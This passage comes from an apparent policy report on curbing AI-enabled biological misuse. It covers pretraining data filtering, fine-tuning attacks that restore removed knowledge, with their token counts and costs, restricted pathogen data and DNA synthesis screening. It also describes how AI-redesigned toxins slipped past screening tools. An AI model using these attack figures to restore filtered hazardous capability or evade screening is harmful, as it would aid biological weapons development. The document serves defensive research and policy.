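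These writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Toner favours a delay of months or years, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short one may help, and Pilz and colleagues want governments to use any delay to prepare. They differ over capabilities against which preparation might not work. There is a good case for a short delay in hacking capabilities, because software makers can use the time to repair flaws for everyone. A delay of many years looks unattainable while well-funded companies in other countries publish their models. For a pathogen that no vaccine could stop in time, each additional year without access might be very valuable, and the objection that restriction is burdensome and imperfect is weaker.

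How well a restriction by one company or country works also depends on what others do. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose that developers openly release a model only when credible evidence shows they can manage its risks, but no common standard exists for such evidence.

Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, began to address this in November 2026, when it published guidelines with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI (described in Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). The guidelines recommend a wider safety margin for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers lose most of their means of preventing misuse once they release the weights. They also base the decision to release a model on four factors: the model's abilities,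 the people who might misuse it, the setting in which they would use it, and society's resilience. Under this approach, a country that repairs its software faster could safely accept the release of a more capable model. It is not yet clear how far the guidelines will change what Z.ai releases.

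## Leaving dangerous material out of training data

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can keep dangerous knowledge out of them by removing the relevant documents from the training data. People who clone a voice or adapt an image model rely on the data the general model was trained on, and filtering removes that help for one subject. An attacker then has to find the missing material and train the model on it. The more data this takes, the stronger the defence, so gains in data efficiency weaken it.

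A little further training can undo most safeguards that a developer adds to an open-weight model after the main training. Filtering removes dangerous material before that training, so the model should have no suppressed knowledge for an attacker to recover. Filtering matters even more for models of DNA and proteins, which work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model.

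### The Deep Ignorance experiments

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. They used knowledge that experts consider related but harmless as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

A language model extracted specialist terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training text and flagged any document containing at least two of those terms, about 8 per cent of the total. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document. A lighter version did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage, when developers add their best material, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those that only shared some vocabulary with the subject. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Filtering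 took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The team tested dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the team did not show the model the options together and instead measured the probability it assigned to each answer. They measured general ability with tests of school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

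The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second version of WMDP-Bio, and the team observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. On the multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, lowered the multiple-choice score further.

The team attacked the models by training each one on the documents that had supplied the specialist terms, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. Harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, so an ordinary user who adapts one won't restore it by accident.

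The longest attack tested ran for 300 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, but the study did not measure that threshold. The attack also went through the same documents twice, so it used only about 150 million different tokens.

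O'Brien's team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about the subject. This had little effect, and further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the false documents still taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it along with a question. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular scientific paper. Given the summary, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. However, no model withstood further training combined with supplied text.

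The team notes that a person who can search for the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is less reassuring if the model can run its own searches and combine many passages. Using a supplied passage is also an extreme form of data efficiency, because the model needs to see the information only once, without any training.

Filtering also works better for some capabilities than for others. Earlier studies found that removing insulting or hateful text from training data sometimes made models less robust to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, while a tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests does not depend on precise knowledge. By the same reasoning, filtering probably offers little protection against hacking, which draws on general coding and reasoning skills that a developer could hardly remove without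 making the model useless to programmers.

### Evo 2's missing viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a Californian research non-profit, and the chip company Nvidia. It learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), it was trained on over 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes, along with genetic material collected from the environment.

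Evo 2's developers left out of its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, animals and plants. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria, which researchers hope to use against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Arc Institute's review of the model's first year, *Evo 2*, reports that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. When testers tried to make the model generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random".

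Later studies tested whether further training could restore what the developers had left out. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that in some cases it could, and quickly. They also found signs that the published model already held some relevant information. They conclude that filtering is not enough by itself.

Nobody could say how much of the lost ability such training restored, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Maiwald's team, which included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training its own models in pairs, with and without viral proteins. The models used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, and ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions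 for other proteins, and the difference grew with model size. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost no more than about $80 in rented computing even for the largest model.

These tests measured knowledge of viral proteins, which falls far short of the ability to cause harm. Someone with such a model would still need laboratory skills and physical DNA, which suppliers can refuse to sell. The $80 excludes the work of finding suitable data, but most of that data is already public for proteins.

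For language models, O'Brien and colleagues expect data, rather than computing power, to be the main obstacle for an attacker. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and O'Brien's team thinks that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Real weapons knowledge may be harder to collect than the WMDP documents, which are fairly harmless. Biological sequences differ in an important way, because public archives have already collected much of the data.

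### How much the barrier varies

*Deep Ignorance* found that restoring the omitted knowledge takes at least as many training tokens as its longest attack used. Estimates from other studies range from a hundred thousand tokens to over a billion.

| Study | Model | Material left out | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Text related to biological weapons | Resistant in attacks of up to 305 million tokens |
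| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins, 3 billion | Viral proteins | Recovered within 1.4 billion tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Language, 1 billion | Medicine | Recovered after 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Language, 1 billion | Medicine | Recovered after 2.09 million tokens |

The last two rows come from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Its barrier for filtering alone is about 3,000 times lower than the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. This seems to be largely because *DETER* used a different measure, counting tokens only until a model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. A model can presumably learn the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it learns enough facts to answer exam questions. The models in *DETER* were also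 smaller. A token count therefore means little without the model and test used, and comparisons within one study are more useful.

Such comparisons suggest that developers can raise the barrier. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. At 1 billion parameters, this raised the barrier about twentyfold compared with filtering alone, and the advantage had grown with each increase in model size. It also somewhat reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to keep.

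In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. This method removes a medical sentence from an article about farming and keeps the rest of the article. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it reduced medical ability as much as training with 7,000 times less computation would have. Removing whole documents was equivalent to using about 30 times less. Their results for document filtering are less encouraging than those of O'Brien's team. Document filtering withstood only about 1.5 times as much further training as a leading method of making a finished model forget, while removing words and phrases withstood 13 times as much as that method.

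All of these methods also take knowledge away from people who need it for defence, such as vaccine developers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes storing each sensitive subject in a separate part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part before release and keep the complete version for approved users. In tests with up to 5 billion parameters, the reduced models closely matched models trained on filtered data. One training run produces every version, so making five versions takes a fifth of the training needed for five separately filtered models.

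### What a tenfold gain would do

After a multiplicative tenfold gain in data efficiency, an attacker who needed 300 million tokens to reach a certain level of knowledge needs only 30 million. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attacker would make two passes through about 2,400 documents instead of all 24,453.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack costs about $50, so saving computation would hardly matter to most attackers, but needing fewer documents could matter a great deal. If collecting all the documents costs $50,000 and the cost is proportional to their number, collecting a tenth of them costs $5,000.

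This calculation assumes that the gain applies to further training as well as to training from scratch. The closest evidence is that Kim's group cut the data needed eighteenfold when it trained an existing model further on mathematical text. The techniques it used reduce overfitting, which is also a problem for an attacker with few documents, so they would probably help with a filtered model too.

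But the model in that experiment already knew a good deal of mathematics, as did the one that improved after training on 1,000 worked solutions. Filtering is meant to keep a model from gaining such knowledge of dangerous subjects. A tenfold gain that depends on earlier knowledge of the subject would therefore be smaller for a well-filtered model, though knowledge of related subjects might still help.

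Maiwald's team expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens because they learn more from each one. The larger models did improve faster, but they needed more tokens to catch up with unfiltered models of the same size, which had moved even further ahead. An attacker only needs to reach the level of capability that makes a model useful for harm, not to match an unfiltered model. If data efficiency improves for everyone, the number of tokens needed to match the unfiltered model can stay at 300 million while the number needed to reach that fixed level falls to 30 million. Studies that measure only how many tokens it takes to match the unfiltered model could miss this drop.

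The attacker also needs enough computing power to exploit the gain. The largest q0 run processed about 74 times as many tokens, counting repeats, as the reference method needed for the same result. If the same ratio applied here, the $50 attack would cost about $3,700, still much less than the $45,000 saved on documents. For a model that needs a hundred times as much computation per token, the attack would cost about $370,000. The assumption about computing power is therefore reasonable for small models but may not hold for the largest open-weight ones, at least until computing gets cheaper.

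Data efficiency can also make filtering less effective before any attacker is involved, because the model learns more from whatever the filter misses. If a filter misses 1 per cent of the relevant documents, a model that is ten times more data-efficient learns as much from them as an earlier model would have learned from 10 per cent. Rathi and Radford mention the concern that data-efficient models might learn from only a few mislabelled examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether such models need more extensive filtering as an open question. A developer can compensate for an unreliable filter by removing more borderline text, as Rathi and Radford found, but this also discards useful text, which is already scarce.

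Better defences could offset the gain. If the barrier with Glarou and Jaggi's suppression fell tenfold, from 2.09 million tokens to 0.21 million, it would still be twice as high as the original barrier with filtering alone. However, the method is new and has been tested only on medicine and on fairly small models. Even 2 million tokens is only about fifteen novels' worth of text.

### Restricting the data itself

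If an attacker's main difficulty is finding the right data, governments can try to keep that data hard to find. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of data on pathogens. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) set out how this could work.

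One proposal sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much the data could help a model learn dangerous properties of viruses. Most data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. At level 1, archives would record who uses the data and limit bulk downloads. Level 2 would require proof of identity, level 3 approval of the intended use, and level 4 screening in advance. To use data at levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their programs to a secure computing centre, which would run them on the data and check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records.

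An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for private as well as publicly funded laboratories. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data well would also make it safer to publish models, because attackers would have less data to train them on.

The restrictions would cover only newly created data, so viral sequences that are already public would stay public, and the $80 attack on a protein model would cost no more than before. The proposal can still help if models can learn things from future data, such as detailed laboratory measurements, that they cannot learn from today's archives. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this but acknowledge that some existing models predict from sequences alone how well viruses will do. If models can learn enough from such basic data, the levels would need revision.

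Maiwald's results give the proposal some support. When the team left out only some groups of viruses, the models became worse mainly at those groups, which suggests that they could not easily infer the missing knowledge from the rest. Maiwald and another of the researchers also helped write the proposal. The protein model ESM3 provides some evidence against it. Its developers had also removed hazardous material, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that testers could often get the model to reconstruct known hazardous proteins.

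A rise in data efficiency would make the rules harder to maintain. The board's decisions about what to restrict would depend partly on how much data an experiment collects, and limits on bulk downloads also depend on the amount of data. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a tenth as much data would be just as useful to an attacker. The board would then have to lower its thresholds and control more ordinary research, or accept weaker protection. Bloomfield and colleagues do want the board to review the rules regularly.

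### Scientists' objections and the position in 2026

Researchers have already had some bad experiences with such controls. The US National Institutes of Health uses committees to decide who may see individual people's genetic data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the committees can take months to decide, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The proposal therefore includes deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body. Secure computing centres are also expensive, and small laboratories could use them only if governments helped to pay.

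Delay would be most harmful during an epidemic. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But somebody has to recognise the outbreak first, and the most useful data in the first weeks may concern related viruses that are not causing an outbreak.

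Defenders also train models on the data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes models that monitor genetic data for signs of a new pathogen and help design treatments. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* says that large biological datasets have sped up the development of medical countermeasures. Approved researchers would keep their access under the proposal, but a small laboratory without the staff to apply might lose it, much as small firms struggle to get access to restricted security models.

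Restrictions in one country also do little if others publish the same data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model can do if they cannot see the data a company or state trained it on.

Another option is to control the tools instead of the data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, recommends stricter user checks for more dangerous tools. This suits tools that run on their developers' computers. It comes too late for Evo 2, because people have already downloaded its weights more than 100,000 times.

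More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general idea of controlling data. Bloomfield and colleagues claim only that the researchers supported data controls, at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework itself. The article also noted that the US government was pushing for speed with the Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI on very large scientific datasets. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* suggests that the national laboratories, which the programme relies on, could host secure training on sensitive data.

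Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create the board, and suggest that the NIH write a first version of the rules if Congress is slow. In October 2026, Maiwald's team still described the controls as a proposal. Euronews (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, as saying that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous. Some developers therefore use their own best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

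## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs physical DNA as well as knowledge or a design. Most laboratories order DNA online from companies that make the requested sequence and deliver it within days. These companies can screen an order before making it, and the screening works the same way regardless of which AI model the customer used or what its developer left out of the training data.

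Biology is the usual example of a field that favours attackers. A contagious pathogen spreads without further effort from the attacker, while defenders have to protect people one at a time. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls the COVID-19 vaccine rollout the fastest in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies. Screening DNA orders is meant to stop an attack before anyone needs a vaccine.

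Cheaper synthesis has widened access to synthetic DNA without any help from AI. Building the poliovirus genome from scratch cost microbiologists $300,000 in 2002, and IFP estimates that the same material now costs under $1,000. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening back to the 2002 experiment. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily.

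Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening and so has an interest in the subject, wrote the IFP essay. With research partners, they compared DNA screening with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it, unlike an order for pipettes, shows what the buyer wants to make as well as who they are.

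### How a supplier checks an order

Screening software compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which come mainly from dangerous viruses and bacteria or encode toxins. If the closest match is a sequence of concern, the software flags the order. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this screening as a rule-out test, meaning one intended to establish that an order is safe. Because different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, the software usually also works out which protein the DNA encodes and compares that.

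A flagged order may be legitimate, since a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus. Staff at the supplier look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that risk depends on who is ordering and why, as well as on the sequence.

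Suppliers use different databases, partly because governments have mostly regulated organisms and toxins without specifying which of their sequences are dangerous. If a database includes everything from a regulated organism, screening software also flags harmless genes. An industry group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences to try to create a common standard.

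Checking customers is more expensive than comparing sequences, which costs little and can be done with free software. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the human check adds 7 to 20 per cent to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2 per cent.

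### Why redesigned proteins are harder to recognise

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Protein-design software can propose a different chain that should fold into nearly the same shape. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Chemists use such software to develop medicines, but someone could also use it to redesign a toxin.

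In nature, proteins with similar sequences usually have similar functions, because they inherited both from a common ancestor. Design software weakens that connection. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that screening may miss reworked versions of known hazards as well as new designs. Researchers have already used Evo 2 to design simple viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the working ones were different enough from known viruses to count as new species.

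### Testing and updating the software

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used openly available design software to generate variants of a known toxin. They wanted to know whether DNA suppliers' screening would recognise the variants. Nearly all passed, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

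They then organised a larger study with DNA suppliers, screening-software makers and biosecurity specialists. *Science* published it in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues). The team tested four screening tools on AI-redesigned versions of many proteins of concern, and some of the tools could not detect them reliably. The companies updated their software during the project, and the preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the updated tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

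The 97 per cent is a mean across tools, so some tools may have done worse. The team used computer predictions to decide which variants were likely to work, so some of the missed 3 per cent would probably fail in a laboratory. Later laboratory experiments with harmless proteins suggested that the design software of the time could not reliably change a protein enough to escape the updated tools while keeping it working.

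In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the updated software on short fragments of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four tools worked well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The team concludes that updated tools work against the design software now in wide use.

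That conclusion will no longer hold if future software can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Tools that compare sequences would then stop working, however often their makers updated the database. Developers are building tools that predict what a sequence does, but none was ready for use in July 2026. Even those may work poorly on short fragments, in which case suppliers would have to rely more on what they know about the customer and the rest of the order.

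### How the team disclosed the weakness

Horvitz's team treated its discovery like a zero-day software vulnerability and followed computer emergency response teams' procedures for responsible disclosure. A biosecurity official at the White House had read the 2023 results and advised against distributing them. The preprint appeared in December 2024, 14 months after the first report, whereas the usual delay for software flaws is 90 days.

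*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it described the work too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. The solution was tiered access, which the journal had never used before. According to The Tech, Horvitz endowed a non-profit group to assess each person who asks for the withheld details and decide how much to share.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison, screening tools are closer to ordinary software than most targets of AI misuse are, because an updated tool applies to every later order at the suppliers that use it. But the update has no effect at suppliers that don't screen, where buyers don't need AI to avoid detection. IFP therefore considers wider use of screening more urgent than better detection of redesigned proteins.

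### Which governments require screening

Governments were slow to require screening even though suppliers asked them to. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes as the head of a synthesis company that follows the industry's voluntary rules. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the order. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in an open letter asking Congress to require screening.

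According to IFP, no screening mandate was in force at that point. The European Union had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, New Zealand had introduced a bill, and Britain had named mandatory screening as a priority.

The United States acted first, but only for research it funds. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

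The previous policy, from 2024, let suppliers vouch for their own screening, and later tests found that some suppliers that claimed to screen did so poorly. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test suppliers and screening software. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), welcomes the change but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

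The policy doesn't apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that also sells to federally funded customers may well screen everyone, but one that sells only to buyers without federal funding has little reason to start screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would close this gap. The Senate version, introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*).

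American rules can affect suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty.

### How much of the market screens

Estimates of screening coverage differ widely, partly because some measure the share of DNA synthesis and others the share of suppliers. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders voluntarily, has suggested that its members represent about 80 per cent of global DNA synthesis. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) cites this figure but adds that nobody knows what share of synthetic DNA suppliers screen. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis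 Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 suppliers worldwide and finds public evidence of screening at only a small fraction of them.

Both could be right if the largest companies screen and most small ones do not. Estimates of America's share also depend on whether they measure sales or count suppliers. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) gives the United States 55 per cent of the world market, while IFP finds that only 25 per cent of the roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, compared with 33 per cent in China and 11 per cent in the EU. For misuse, the number of suppliers matters more than their sales, because an attacker needs only one that will fill the order.

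IFP wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030. Even if the United States, China and the EU all required screening and every supplier there complied, only about 70 per cent of suppliers of gene-length DNA would be covered. Reaching the target would also take requirements in other countries or voluntary screening. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that the two governments should discuss screening in their AI talks, since it places little burden on AI developers and neither country has a strong reason to oppose it.

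The 80 per cent target comes from a model in which an attacker chooses a supplier, may be caught, and may try again. In IFP's results, screening achieves very little while few suppliers do it and improves quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60 per cent. A simplified version, offered here as an illustration, shows why. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, s the probability that screening catches a dangerous order, and r the probability that being caught ends the attempt for good, because the police intervene or the attacker gives up. An attacker who picks suppliers at random eventually succeeds with probability

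(1 − cs)/(1 − cs(1 − r)).

The table assumes that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders.

| Suppliers that screen | Success if r = 0.1 | Success if r = 0.5 | Success if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

In the middle column, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent would reduce the attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and going from 90 to 100 per cent would reduce it by 14. If suppliers refuse dangerous orders but never report them, r is close to zero and a persistent attacker nearly always succeeds eventually. The American requirement to report flagged orders could therefore be as valuable as the requirement to screen.

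The formula assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen orders. If they can, they go to one that doesn't. IFP therefore opposes public lists of suppliers that screen. But under the new American policy, researchers need some way to find out which suppliers are certified, and that may also help attackers work out which are not.

IFP supports its case for partial coverage by citing LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because car thieves steal repeatedly, while someone who wants to make a pathogen may need only a few successful orders. If 2 per cent of cars have transmitters, a thief who steals 50 cars has a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one with a transmitter.

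### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The machines are useful to researchers who don't want to wait for a delivery. Few are in use so far, but the sequences they can make are getting longer.

The new American policy requires new machines bought with federal money to run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories are exempt. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but doesn't require it, an omission that worries Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins.

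Timing matters because manufacturers can build screening into a new DNA synthesizer far more easily than they can add it to thousands already sold. IFP says cryptographic methods would allow screening even on machines with no internet connection. It also says that nobody in the world works full-time on securing these machines.

Orders for short DNA pieces are harder to screen than orders for gene-length DNA. There may be five times as many suppliers, and a short piece reveals less about its purpose. A customer can also divide an order among several companies, none of which sees the whole. Some groups have begun work on a clearinghouse where suppliers could compare orders, but competitors would have to share information about their customers.

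### Experts' estimates of the net effect

For most kinds of misuse other than biology, nobody has estimated what happens when the attacker's capability and the defence both change. For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Fifty-nine per cent of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

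The survey's respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| No particular AI capability | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
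| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would have to keep their leading models closed and prevent users from getting round the models' restrictions, and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove about 90 per cent of the increase in risk in the influenza scenario. If the annual risk stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 per cent without the AI capability, 12 per cent with it, and 4 per cent with the safeguards added.

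Neither safeguard is in place. Open-weight models are months behind the leading closed ones, and the American screening policy is narrower than the policy described in the survey. The 0.4 per cent figure is also not an estimate of what screening would achieve alone.

### How far to trust the estimates

The respondents underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. Most expected it to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If their median estimate of the risk was right, the annual risk should already have risen to 1.5 per cent.

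A second survey by the same institute suggests that the test result meant less than previously thought. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, had run a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Some could use the internet and AI models, and the rest could use only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

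The median forecast was 27 per cent for the group with AI and 12 per cent for the group without. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent, or about four and five people. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40 and 30 per cent. After learning the results, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

Experts had therefore underestimated what AI could do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner at the bench. They also disagreed about the risk itself. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents put it at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. Nobody can check such forecasts against a record of similar events, and both surveys counted accidental releases, which screening for malicious buyers would do little to prevent. The direction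 of the answers is more informative than the numbers. Experts thought that AI could raise the risk several times over and that safeguards could remove most of the increase.

### Whether biology favours the attacker

The trial is some of the best evidence that physical work limits attackers. All participants had access to the knowledge, and the organisers supplied the materials, but more than nine in ten still failed. An attacker would also have to obtain those materials without attracting attention. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

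But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and bad advice may have been part of the obstacle. An analysis by the non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, found that the models often gave participants wrong information. Better models would remove that problem, but novices would still need practice. The group with AI also did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, according to IFP's writers, who helped fund the trial. The forecasters expected only 11 per cent of novices with AI to complete the main tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2030, but they have underestimated AI before.

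AI can also help defenders with the biology. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that capture a pathogen so that a test can detect it, and others that attach to influenza or the COVID-19 virus and might become treatments. These gains reach patients slowly because a promising protein still has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. This delay makes biology look so favourable to attackers, and is also why Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to limit the spread of some capabilities.

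Screening doesn't have the same delay. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, suppliers that don't screen are gaps in the defence, and saturation means that every supplier screens well. Reaching saturation for gene-length DNA would require changing the practice of about 200 companies, which is much easier than vaccinating billions of people. Universal screening would still leave other routes open, such as stealing a live pathogen or modifying one, so the balance between attack and defence in biology depends on which step of an attack is considered. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks as well.

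Cost is a weak objection to mandatory screening. IFP cites a British analysis that estimated £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent and a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies annual costs of about £60 million. The most uncertain part of the calculation is how many pandemics screening would prevent. But even if the benefits were only about 30% of the estimate, they would roughly cover the costs.

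The objection that defence is too slow is stronger, though governments, not biology, cause the delay in screening. The American policy came out 15 months late. NTI wants Congress to pass a law covering all suppliers early in its next term, which begins in January 2027, and to give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, the whole American market would not have binding rules until 2028.
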